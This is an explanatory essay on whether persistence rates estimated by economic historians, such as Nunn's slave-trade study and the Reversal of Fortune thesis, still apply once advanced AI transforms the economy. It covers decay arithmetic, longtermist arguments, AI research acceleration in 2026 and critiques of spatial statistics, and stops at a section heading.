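# Do historical persistence rates apply to a world transformed by advanced AI?

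## What is a persistence rate, and why might advanced AI change it?

A persistence rate is the speed at which the effect of an event fades. The evidence for such rates comes mostly from persistence studies, in which economic historians link past events or conditions to outcomes decades or centuries later. Some philosophers have used the results to judge how long the effects of present actions will last. Advanced AI makes this use doubtful, because once AI does most economic, scientific and administrative work, effects might fade much faster or much more slowly than they used to.

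A persistence study usually compares places that an event hit hard with otherwise similar places that it barely touched. Researchers compare something they can observe today, such as income or how far people trust their neighbours. After allowing for other differences between the places, they treat the remaining gap as an estimate of the surviving effect. Something must have carried that effect across the years, such as the way parents raise children, a law still in force, inherited wealth, or the location of a city. This is called a transmission channel, and whether historical persistence rates still apply in a world with advanced AI depends largely on what happens to these channels.

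### How to describe an effect that fades

In the simplest model, an effect loses the same proportion of what remains each year. If it starts at size E₀ and decays at a yearly rate r, a share e^(−rt) remains after t years, where e is about 2.718. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the effect to disappear, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. Adding up what remains at every moment from the start onwards gives the total effect, E₀ / r.

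An effect with a half-life of 50 years has a rate r of 0.693 / 50, or 0.0139, so it loses a little under 1.4% of its remaining strength each year. If its starting size is 1, its total is 1 / 0.0139, or about 72 effect-years, where one effect-year is the starting effect at full strength for one year. Three quarters of that total comes in the first century. The same calculations for other half-lives give the following results.

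| Half-life | Yearly rate r | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Total effect-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0693 | 0.1% | practically nothing | 14 |
| 50 years | 0.0139 | 25% | 0.0001% | 72 |
| 500 years | 0.00139 | 87% | 25% | 721 |
| 5,000 years | 0.000139 | 99% | 87% | 7,213 |

An action's total effect is proportional to the effect's half-life, so a tenfold error in the rate produces a tenfold error in the estimate of how much the action matters overall.

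To estimate a rate from a historical study, we solve the formula for r. If 40% of an effect is left after 150 years, r is −ln(0.4) / 150, or about 0.006, and the half-life is about 113 years. This calculation requires an estimate of the effect's initial size, which a study of present-day outcomes may not provide. It also assumes that the rate was constant. An effect might instead drop steeply for a generation and then level off, which a single later measurement cannot show.

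The formula also covers effects that end abruptly. Suppose a law stays fully in force until someone repeals it, and the chance of repeal is the same every year. The law's expected strength, averaged over the possibilities, still falls along the curve e^(−rt). So a persistence rate can describe either slow erosion or a steady risk of an abrupt end.

### Why duration matters to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the far future should often decide what we do now. The Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, and if people are around for much of that time, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Even a slight improvement to all those lives would outweigh almost anything an action could achieve this decade, but only an action whose effects last can bring that about. If an effect has a 50-year half-life, about a millionth of it is left after a thousand years,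 which is when the "far future" begins in Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. The paper models persistence using a yearly rate of events that nullify an action's effects. In one version of the model, spending on existential risk beats spending on public health only if that rate is below about 0.000135, which is equivalent to a half-life of some 5,100 years.

It is easy to make something last if it doesn't matter what lasts. Tarsney gives the example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will very probably still be there in a million years but will have made no difference to anybody. Longtermists need effects that are both durable and important, and the historical record is relevant to these.

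The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, uses that record to argue that longtermism applies to far fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. He calls his first argument "rapid diminution". An action could have long-run impacts of many sizes, and larger impacts are normally less likely. The rare enormous outcomes dominate the action's expected value if the probabilities shrink more slowly than the impacts grow, but they add next to nothing if the probabilities shrink faster. Thorstad illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero whose standard deviation is equal to ten lives saved. On that curve, the chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and the chance of one worth billions is too small to affect any calculation. He claims only that most actions have thin tails of this general kind, not that long-run impacts always follow a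 bell curve.

Thorstad's evidence for thin tails is the persistence literature. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have also reported lasting effects of the plough on the division of labour between men and women, of the African slave trade on trust and income, and of the medieval Church on personality. In a talk on the same argument, Thorstad said he believes at least two of these are genuine. He replies that such findings are few and contested (the next section covers how well they hold up), and that nearly all of the events behind them also had enormous short-run effects, as with the slave trade, which killed and enslaved millions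 of people. Longtermists need cases where the later effects are far larger than the immediate ones, and the literature offers hardly any.

This is good evidence against the idea that big events automatically have big lasting effects. It is weaker evidence about the course of the world as a whole, because comparing places can't detect an effect they all share equally, however long it lasts. Thorstad concedes something close to this in a note, pointing out that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended a major war and that the consequences of that also reached unbombed cities.

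Thorstad also allows an exception for the Space Guard Survey, for which the United States Congress paid about $70 million in the 1990s and which mapped some 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. If early warning of an impact ever prevented human extinction, the benefit would not fade the way a bombed city's poverty fades, since survival can continue for a very long time. He doubts that most work on AI risk qualifies for the same exception, because the AI industry is large, rich and hard for outsiders to influence. Effective altruists, a movement of donors and researchers to which many longtermists belong, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making it more careful, and many of them now think that it has not been a strong advocate for safety.

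### Washing out

A lasting effect can still be useless as a guide to action if nobody can tell in advance whether it will be good or bad. Rome's sack of Carthage surely changed the modern world, but historians still can't say whether for better or worse. Thorstad uses "washing out" to describe how an action's possible benefits and harms offset each other in its expected value when they are about equally likely and equally large. The phrase is also used more broadly for any fading or cancelling that leaves no predictable effect.

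He borrows a simple model to show how weak forecasts produce this result. A forecaster starts with no idea whether an action will help or harm, so her estimate of its long-run value centres on zero, with variance P. She then makes a forecast, s, whose errors have variance N. By Bayes' rule, she should expect a value of only D × s, where D = 1 / (1 + N/P). D approaches zero as forecasting gets harder and N grows. If N is nine times P, D is 0.1, and she should treat a forecast of a hundred lives saved as ten.

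D and the decay rate r both shrink the weight of the future, but r describes what happens to the effect in the world, while D describes how much anyone can know about it beforehand. AI could move them in different directions. If AI systems kept an institution running unchanged for a thousand years, its r would be tiny, but its founders might still have been wrong about whether it would do good.

### Two opposed hypotheses

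The rates in the persistence literature come from farming and industrial societies in which people did nearly all of the thinking and governing. Statisticians use the term "external validity" for whether an estimate from one setting holds in another. There are reasonable grounds to think that persistence in a world run by AI could be either higher or lower than these rates.

One hypothesis is that AI will make historical effects fade faster. Effects last only as long as something sustains them, and rapid technological change replaces the things that do. A town's advantage in a skilled trade matters little once machines do the work, and the local firms, schools and habits that grew up around the trade may disappear too. If AI produces a century's worth of invention in ten years, and old effects fade in proportion to the pace of invention, then a half-life of 50 years becomes one of five.

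The rival hypothesis is that AI will lengthen persistence by letting people fix values and institutions in place. Effects faded in the past partly because the people who carried them died, and their successors misremembered or disagreed. Software does not age and can be copied exactly. A government that used AI systems to uphold a rule might keep it in force long after any human civil service would have drifted away from it.

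Both could be right about different things. During the AI transition, when AI takes over most economic, scientific and administrative work, the income gap between two towns might vanish within a few years, while a decision made in those same years about who controls the AI systems might last for centuries. A single average persistence rate would not describe either case well.

Two other terms turn up constantly in these arguments, and they mean different things from persistence:

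- Persistence is the survival of an effect over time.
- Path dependence is the dependence of a later outcome on which of several possible earlier events happened.
- Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it.

An effect can persist for centuries without being locked in. For example, a city may remain a thousand years after the reason for its location has disappeared, even though its people could leave.

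### How fast AI was advancing in late 2026

This would be a remote concern if the AI transition were a century away, but AI now does a good deal of AI research, which is the best reason to think the transition is closer. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

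OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps. By mid-August 2026, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In October, the agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to later company figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

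The underlying models are also improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

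These numbers are relevant to when the transition might come, but they don't measure how quickly laws, firms or customs turn over. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

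Even on a much slower schedule, most of the future effects of present actions would come after the transition. Suppose the transition comes in ten years. An effect that begins today with a half-life of 50 years will still have 87% of its strength by then. At that historical rate, it would produce about 72 effect-years in total, nine before the transition and 63 after. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the transition changes only how fast the effect fades afterwards. The first nine effect-years then stay the same, but the total falls to about 16 if the half-life drops to five years and rises to about 6,300 if the half-life increases to 5,000 years.

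## How well established are long-lasting effects in history?

The half-lives in the examples so far were only illustrations. To replace them with a historical figure, we need good evidence that some past events still have effects, and measurements of how fast those effects have faded. Economists have published a lot of evidence for lasting effects, much of it disputed, but very few such measurements.

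### Nunn's study of the slave trades

One of the best-known persistence studies is Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008). Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders shipped about 12 million people out of Africa across the Atlantic and took another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Nunn asked whether the countries that lost the most people are poorer today as a result.

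Nunn first had to estimate how many people each country had lost. Shipping records, including a database of 34,584 Atlantic voyages, showed how many captives left each stretch of coast, but many had come from further inland. So he combined these records with plantation inventories, court records and other documents that listed captives' ethnic identities. For the Atlantic trade, these documents covered 80,656 people. If 100,000 people left from a coastal country's ports, and the documents listed four people from that country for every one from the landlocked country behind it, Nunn would assign 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the landlocked one. He tested the method on three samples of people whose port and ethnicity were both known, and it identified the right origin for between 83% and 98% of them.

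Nunn then compared exports of enslaved people per square kilometre with income per person in 2000 across 52 countries. After he allowed for colonial rulers, geography and natural resources, a country with twice the exports had an income per person about 7% lower. Researchers often express such results in standard deviations, which measure how widely a quantity varies, so that they can compare studies of different things. A country with (log) exports one standard deviation higher had (log) income 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations lower, depending on which other factors he allowed for.

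Nunn found that the areas with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, later exported more captives. This is evidence against the simple alternative explanation that the poorest societies sold the most captives and have stayed poor ever since. Portuguese merchants looked for organised states to trade with, such as the kingdom of Kongo, which had a currency and developed markets. In Gabon, violent resistance kept the trade small.

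Nunn also used an instrumental variable, which changes the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. His instruments were each country's distances to the main markets or export ports of the four slave trades. Caribbean planters wanted labour because their land suited sugar, regardless of how close they were to Africa. A country's distance from them therefore affected how many people it lost, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. The estimated effect was about twice as large as before. However, the distances predicted exports only weakly once Nunn controlled for geography, and in one version the 95% confidence interval ran from minus infinity to plus infinity. Distance from the Caribbean might also affect income in other ways, such as through ordinary trade. Nunn replies that outside Africa the same distances have no clear relationship with income.

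Nunn proposed that the effect lasted through ethnic division and weak states. Villages raided each other for captives, people sold captives to buy the weapons they needed for protection, and several kingdoms collapsed. Countries with higher slave exports had less developed states in the nineteenth century and are more ethnically divided today. Nunn calls this part of his work exploratory because 52 countries are too few to separate one channel from another.

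### Sevilla's pooled estimate

Jaime Sevilla, in *Persistence: A Critical Review*, re-examined Nunn's study along with six others. Their subjects were:

- the slave trades and trust in Africa
- ploughs and women's employment
- the medieval Church and individualism
- medieval and Nazi-era antisemitism in German towns
- medieval trading ports and Hindu–Muslim violence
- self-government in medieval Italian cities and modern civic life

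He reran the main calculations where he could get the data, and corrected for the number of outcomes each team had tested, because a team that tests more outcomes is more likely to find an effect by chance.

Nunn's causal result did not hold up well. When Sevilla added controls for earlier prosperity to those for geography, the estimate fell from 0.53 to 0.36 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.34, so the true effect could easily be zero. He rated the Church study as the best evidence of a long-term correlation, though it had no natural experiment to show causation. In the trust study, 43% of respondents had moved away from their ancestral home, so the study could compare the effect of where people lived with that of where their families came from. The family's history mattered about three times as much, which suggests that parents had passed something on.

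Sevilla pooled the correlations and got an average of 0.28. He had only five estimates of causal effects, which averaged 0.11 with a standard error of 0.02. He calls both averages naive. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, and the weights below follow from his standard errors.

| Causal estimate | Size (ignoring sign) | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and income | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.5% |
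| Slave trades and trust | 0.10 | 0.03 | 63% |
| Ploughs and women's employment | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.1% |
| Trading ports and religious violence | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| Italian self-government and wartime resistance | 0.11 | 0.04 | 36% |

The figure of 0.11 comes almost entirely from two studies. The trust result disappears without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, although they make up a quarter of the sample and there is no obvious reason to exclude them. Sevilla found the Italian result himself, using medals awarded to cities for resisting fascism, after the outcomes emphasised in the original paper did not prove robust. He says he picked the results that best survived his own criticism. He also averaged effect sizes without their signs, so random errors could not cancel out.

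The coefficient of 0.11 means that a difference of one standard deviation in the historical event causes a difference of 0.11 standard deviations in the modern outcome. With a single explanatory variable, the share of variance explained is the square of the coefficient, so the event would explain about 1.2% of the variance between places, not 11%.

### Why the coefficient is not a decay rate

The 0.11 is the size of the effect now, not the share of it that is left. A persistence rate also requires the size at the start, which nobody measured. If the effect began at 1 and fell to 0.11 over 500 years, its half-life is 500 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.11), or about 157 years. If it began at 0.3, the half-life is about 345 years, and if it began at 0.11, it has not faded.

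The starting date matters just as much. The slave trades lasted five centuries, so the time since "the event" could be 100 years or 600, depending on whether one counts from their end or their start.

| Effect at the start | Half-life if 100 years have passed | Half-life if 500 years have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 years | 157 years |
| 0.3 | 69 years | 345 years |
| 0.15 | 223 years | 1,117 years |
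| 0.11 | no decay | no decay |

Standardised units can also make an effect seem to fade when it hasn't. If incomes across Africa spread out for some unrelated reason, the same gap in income equals fewer standard deviations.

Researchers can estimate a rate only if they measure the same outcome at several dates, which they rarely do. Sevilla found no obvious relationship between the size of the seven effects and how long they had lasted. He concluded that it is an open question whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow.

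Nunn has incomes for several dates, and the effect in his data grew over time. He split his 52 countries into a high-export half and a low-export half. The low-export countries were already richer in 1950, and the gap widened considerably after most of Africa became independent, so no positive decay rate fits it. His explanation is that weak local states mattered less while colonial governments were in charge.

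An effect can also seem to vanish and then come back. *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (Voth 2020), a survey of the field, describes research on Austrian towns that suffered in the Turkish invasions of 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. They became more right-wing than others after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. A study that compared only the invasions and recent votes would find a strong effect after more than 300 years and miss the long period without one.

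Voth also compares national incomes in 1500, 1700, 1820 and 1998. Incomes in 1500 explain 20% of the variation in 1998, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. If the correlation started at 1 and decayed at a constant rate, its half-life would be about 430 years. This is probably the nearest thing to a long-run rate in this literature, but it isn't the decay rate of any event. A country may have been rich in 1500 and be rich now because it has good harbours, without its wealth in 1500 having had any lasting effect. The average also doesn't show some dramatic reversals, in which rich places became poor.

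### Could the correlations be accidents of geography?

Neighbouring places resemble each other, and many things change gradually across a map. In Italy, for instance, many things differ between north and south. Two variables with patterns like this will often be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. And since neighbouring towns are not independent pieces of evidence, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty can make a result look far more certain than it is.

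Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real variable did. The following year, in *Understanding Persistence*, he added basic controls for geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

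The fullest critique is a 2024 paper by Timothy Conley and Morgan Kelly, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. The *Journal of International Economics* published a version of it in 2025. They begin by simulating 250 imaginary towns, each with two unrelated random values that vary smoothly across the map. Economists usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. This should happen about 5% of the time with unrelated variables, but it happened 38% of the time in the simulation, and 8% of the t-statistics were above 4.

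Conley and Kelly then ran a placebo test on real studies, which they could do for 24 of their 30. They measured how strongly nearby places resembled each other in the historical variable, after removing broad trends. They generated many fake variables with the same degree of resemblance and reran the original regression with each fake in place of the real variable. The fakes have no effect on anything, so a sound method should find about 5% of them significant. The real variable should also stand out clearly from the fakes. In 21 of the 24 studies, the original method found more than 10% of the fakes significant, and in seven the real variable did not stand out at the 5% level.

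Finally, they applied a stricter method to all 30 studies. They added flexible controls for location and grouped the data into a few large blocks, usually four, so that a cluster of similar towns no longer counted as many separate observations. Only two were still significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. The table gives p-values for five of the 30. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.

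| Study | As published | With simple geographical trends | With the stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| Slave trades and trust | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Prussia | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish Inquisition and local income | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

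Nunn's income study did fairly well on the early tests, and its final p-value was 0.09 in one of Conley and Kelly's less demanding calculations. The trust study did much worse under the stricter method. It supplies 63% of the weight in Sevilla's average, though Sevilla used a different regression from the same paper.

Voth, who co-wrote two of the 30 studies, had already replied to Kelly's first version. He objected mainly that Kelly had tested the simplest regression in each paper and ignored later ones that accounted for geography. In the simplest regression on Prussian literacy, random noise outperformed the real variable 56% of the time. When Voth used the full set of controls, it did so only 1% of the time. He concluded that most of the problem was a myth.

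This was a fair objection, and Conley and Kelly's later paper largely meets it by using regressions with full controls. With those controls, their placebo test supports Voth's view of Prussia. The result weakens only under their stricter method, so the remaining dispute is about how strict to be. Voth thinks a standard correction, which Conley devised in 1999, is enough. In Conley and Kelly's simulations, that correction still produces too many false positives when neighbouring places are very similar.

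But a test this strict would miss many real effects, because with four blocks a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Conley and Kelly say that they have not shown the effects to be absent: "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". In 18 of the 27 studies that they could divide into regions, they also found at least one region where the effect was in the opposite direction from the overall effect.

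The two sides have since moved closer on method. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) presents software that detects and corrects for an extreme form of this problem, in which values drift across the map without returning to any average. Sascha Becker also co-wrote the Prussian study, and he and Voth now treat spurious spatial results as a problem to test for rather than a myth.

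### Effects that survived long enough to study

Published results would be a poor guide to the typical event even if they were all correct, because economists look for the origins of things that exist today and journals prefer papers that find them. For example, Voth knew of no paper reporting that places which persecuted witches treat women worse today, though there are good reasons to expect this. He suspects that the link can't be shown, and points out that surveys of persistence hardly ever include such failures.

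The field's definition has a similar effect. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes a review of journals from 2000 to 2021 by Tom Pepinsky and a co-author. They counted only effects that operate over a decade or more, so they would have excluded one that disappeared after five years. Half of the causal claims they found concern decades and 47% concern centuries.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Imagine 100 events, of which 90 have effects with a half-life of 30 years and ten have effects with a half-life of 500 years. After 300 years, the effects of the 90 have about 0.1% of their original strength, and the effects of the ten have 66%. Economists could detect only the ten and would correctly report a half-life of 500 years for each, but anyone who took that as typical would be wrong about the other 90 events.

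False positives have the same effect. A researcher with 20 historical variables and 20 modern outcomes can run 400 regressions, and about 20 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses in advance, as development economists often do.

### What can serve as a baseline?

Some effects certainly last for centuries, and the best examples don't depend on contested statistics. Most Mexicans speak Spanish because of a conquest in the sixteenth century. Voth describes research by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch on towns after the fall of Rome. In France the Roman towns survived, and people stayed in them even where the location had become poor. In Britain the Roman towns collapsed, and the medieval towns that replaced them were much more likely to have good access to rivers or the coast. The French towns were still at a disadvantage many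 centuries after the empire fell.

Other effects are much shorter. For example, the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were reduced for about a decade. Economists who surveyed Germans after reunification estimated that eastern attitudes towards the state would take one to two generations to match western ones. This estimate is uncertain because later research found that the two regions already differed before communism.

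The effects in these cases lasted from about ten years to well over a thousand. How long an effect lasts seems to depend heavily on what carries it, and a language or a town site is a very different carrier from a political attitude. An average half-life would fit none of these cases, and the published studies are too selective a sample to estimate one. A forecast about a world with advanced AI can therefore draw a wide range of possible rates from history, but not a single number.

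## Did the Industrial Revolution erase earlier advantages?

Some of the effects in the last section began in farming societies and are still visible in industrial ones, so they have already lasted through a change of technological regime, which is a long period with one dominant way of producing. The shift from farming to industry, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, is the best-studied of these changes. We can use it to check whether places that were rich under the old technology stayed rich under the new one.

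Earlier advantages generally lasted in Europe, but among the countries that Europeans colonised, many of the richest places fell behind and some of the poorest overtook them. Industry probably caused this reversal by increasing the effects of the past rather than erasing them. Colonial rulers had set up very different laws and governments in different places, and those differences mattered much more once there were factories to build.

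### Rich and poor colonies since 1500

In 1500, Mexico, Peru and India had large towns and productive farms, while most of North America and Australia had little farming. Today the regions that had little farming are richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *Reversal of Fortune* (2002) tested whether this reversal holds across former colonies.

Nobody has income statistics for 1500, so "Reversal of Fortune" uses two proxies for wealth. The first is urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. Large towns could exist only where farmers grew a surplus and could transport it. Around 1900, the earliest date with good data, a country that was ten percentage points more urban was on average about 46% richer. The second is the number of people per square kilometre of arable land. This is available for more countries, including those in sub-Saharan Africa, but it is less reliable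 because a crowded country may have less for each person.

They then compared each proxy with income per person in 1995. A negative coefficient means that places that were richer in 1500 tended to be poorer in 1995. The urbanisation and density coefficients are in different units, so only their signs can be compared.

| Countries | Proxy for wealth in 1500 | Coefficient | Standard error | Number |
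|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former colonies | Urbanisation | −0.078 | 0.026 | 41 |
| The same without the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Urbanisation | −0.046 | 0.026 | 37 |
| Former colonies | Log population density | −0.38 | 0.06 | 91 |
| The same without those four | Log population density | −0.32 | 0.06 | 87 |
| Never colonised | Urbanisation | +0.068 | 0.023 | 43 |
| Europe only | Urbanisation | +0.077 | 0.023 | 32 |

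The figure of −0.078 means that a former colony ten percentage points more urban than another in 1500 had, on average, less than half the other's income in 1995. A colony with twice the population density of another had an income about 23% lower on average.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Guatemala and Uruguay. They estimate that 9.2% of people in Guatemala lived in towns in 1500 and nobody in Uruguay did. If the relationship between town living and income was the same then as it was around 1900, Guatemala was about 42% richer (e^(0.038 × 9.2) = 1.42). The coefficient for 1995 predicts that Uruguay would be 105% richer (e^(0.078 × 9.2) = 2.05), which is close to the real gap. The gap reversed and grew, whereas a drift back towards the average would only have shrunk Guatemala's lead.

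No decay rate can describe this reversal, because under the formula e^(−rt) an advantage shrinks towards zero but never becomes a disadvantage. Urbanisation in 1500 explains 19% of the variation in the former colonies' incomes in 1995, which is equivalent to a correlation of −0.44. Voth's comparison of national incomes in 1500 and 1998 had a correlation of +0.45, which implies a half-life of about 430 years. Anyone who applied that half-life to the former colonies would wrongly predict that the places more urbanised in 1500 were still richer in 1995.

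The numbers for 1500 are rough, though. Acemoglu and colleagues gave Uruguay and eight other countries a value of zero because historians know of no towns there. Guatemala's 9.2% is an estimate for Central America as a whole, so Belize, Costa Rica and Honduras have the same value and are hardly separate pieces of evidence. When the three economists grouped the colonies into 14 civilisations to allow for this, the relationship was still negative and significant. The result also depends on which historian's town estimates are used. The coefficient is −0.126 with Bairoch's estimates but −0.041 with Eggimann's, and the Eggimann result is no longer significant without the four settler countries.

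### Why the reversal came with industry

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the institutions colonisers set up depended on what was profitable. Where many people already lived, colonisers could force them to work in mines and on plantations, and could take over existing tax and tribute systems. They therefore set up what Acemoglu and colleagues call extractive institutions, which concentrated power in a small elite that could seize what others produced. Where few people lived, there was little to extract, and Europeans settled in large numbers instead. Settlers had to live under the laws themselves, and the poorer ones demanded rights like those they had at home, so property became secure for much more of the population. Disease strengthened the pattern, since malaria and yellow fever made many densely populated areas deadly for Europeans.

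The early history of Buenos Aires shows how this worked. A large Spanish expedition founded the city in 1536, but the local people were few and moved around, and the Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to grow food. The starving Spaniards moved upriver to Asunción, where more people lived in settled communities. There the Spaniards enslaved people and founded the colony of Paraguay. Argentina came later, with more European settlers and little forced labour.

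Extractive colonies did well for a long time. Planters who owned the land and controlled the workers had good reasons to invest in sugar, and much of the Caribbean and Spanish America was richer per person than British North America until the eighteenth century. Industry was different because it needed investment and ideas from people outside the elite, who in these colonies could not be sure of keeping what they earned. The elites had little to gain from factories that others would own, and they feared new industries would threaten their power.

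The dates fit this account. The American colonies that had been less urban in 1500 overtook the more urban ones between about 1750 and 1850. If plunder or disease had caused this reversal directly, it should have come soon after the conquest. In 1750 industrial output per person was still higher in India than in the future United States, at 7 against 4 on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. By 1913 the United States had risen to 126 and India had fallen to 2.

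Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated how much institutions mattered as the opportunity to industrialise grew. They scored each country from 1 to 7 for how tightly its political system limited its rulers, and used Britain's total industrial output as a measure of the opportunity. Each extra point of the product of the two went with 0.132 points more industrial output per person. British output rose from 16 to 115 on its own index between 1800 and 1913, and the United States scored about six points higher than India on limits to rulers. By this estimate, industrial output per person should have risen about 78 points more in the United States than in India (0.132 × 6 × 99). It actually rose 121 points more.

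So the same difference in institutions had a far larger effect on income in 1913 than in 1800. Measuring the effect of colonial institutions in 1700 would have shown little harm, or even a benefit, and extrapolating from that would not have predicted the later effect. Industrialisation reordered countries by income because it amplified the effects of institutions that colonisers had chosen earlier.

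This estimate comes from only eight countries, and four of them are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The institutional score may also reflect something else, such as education. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that poor education may be one of the main ways extractive institutions held industry back.

"Reversal of Fortune" also tests more directly whether institutions explain why colonized places that were densely populated in 1500 tend to be poorer today. If they do, population density in 1500 should not help predict modern income once institutions are controlled for. To separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth itself, the paper uses the death rates of early European settlers as an instrumental variable for institutions. The coefficient on density then shrank from −0.38 to around −0.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The economist David Albouy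 has since disputed many of those death rates, so this result is weaker support than it seemed in 2002.

Industrialization alone did not reverse the ranking of rich and poor countries. Europe industrialized too, and the European countries that were more urban in 1500 are still richer on average. Chanda and Putterman (2005), in *Early Starts, Reversals and Catchup in The Process of Economic Development*, found that societies that started farming and formed governments early have usually grown faster than others, and that the reversal after 1500 was an exception. China and India have been catching up again in recent decades.

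### How much depends on four countries?

In *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2011), Bandyopadhyay and Green make the strongest objection to the data. They replaced the urbanisation figures with a measure that covers more countries, and the correlation with modern income became positive, though not statistically significant. They also argued that the original density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land. With better figures, the negative relationship was no longer robust. In the 2010 version of the paper, they concluded that there was at best a reversal for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and at worst none for the other former colonies.

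Acemoglu and colleagues had themselves found that their density result changed little when they dropped the four countries or used the amount of arable land in 1995. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which historical figures to trust. But their urbanisation result was already much weaker without the four countries, and what remains of it depends on the source used for town populations.

The remaining evidence is the contrast between four sparsely populated countries that became rich and the great centres of Asia and Latin America that did not. That is an enormous change in the world economy, but it is weak evidence for a general law because the four countries have a lot in common. All of them were largely British settler colonies where Europeans displaced most of the earlier inhabitants.

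### Places reversed, but populations did not

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the reversal they describe is in the fortunes of territories. The people who lived in North America or New Zealand in 1500 did not become relatively rich, and many of their communities did not survive colonisation. Most of those who became rich there were immigrants and their descendants.

Chanda, Cook and Putterman, in *Persistence of Fortune* (2014), followed the people instead. They used estimates from Putterman and Weil's *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, which show what share of each country's population in 2000 descended from the people of every other country in 1500. For each modern country, they averaged the conditions of 1500 across the places where its people's ancestors lived, weighting each place by its share of the ancestors. If 70% of a country's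 ancestors came from a place that was 12% urban and 30% from a place with no towns, the country's adjusted urbanisation is 0.7 × 12%, or 8.4%, even if its own territory had no towns.

Using the original measures of wealth, Chanda and colleagues confirmed the reversal for territories but found that populations' advantages persisted among their descendants. They also tried the number of years since farming began, how long a place had had a state, and its level of technology in 1500. On these measures, populations' advantages persisted at least as strongly, and even territories showed no reversal.

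In their online appendix, Chanda and colleagues found no negative relationship between population density in 1500 and modern income across 37 former colonies with little immigration, even before adjusting for ancestry. This suggests that the reversal in the original result came mainly from places where the population had changed.

Persistence by ancestry also depends partly on the four settler countries. Without those four and the city-states, the adjusted density figures no longer predict income, but the farming figures remain significant in four of the five versions in the appendix. In the version that controls for latitude, a country whose people's ancestors farmed for an extra thousand years is about 20% richer.

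The appendix also has the same kind of regression for incomes in 1960 and 2009, now with the settler countries included. The coefficient on ancestral farming was 0.24 in 1960 and 0.32 in 2009, and it also rose in the other four versions. The samples differ slightly, with 71 and 79 countries, but there is no sign that the link was fading.

It is harder to say what the ancestors passed on. Chanda and colleagues favour human capital, meaning education and skills. But migrants also brought languages, money and trading contacts, and European settlers brought their laws and took control of governments. Ancestry and institutions therefore spread together, so it is difficult to separate their effects by comparing countries. In earlier work, Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries' current racial make-up did not account for the reversal.

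National averages can also hide what happened to groups within a country. The United States is rich, and so are the countries many Americans' ancestors came from, but this does not show that every group kept its old position. Slavery and conquest destroyed the wealth and institutions of many ancestors of today's Americans.

### Regions within the same country

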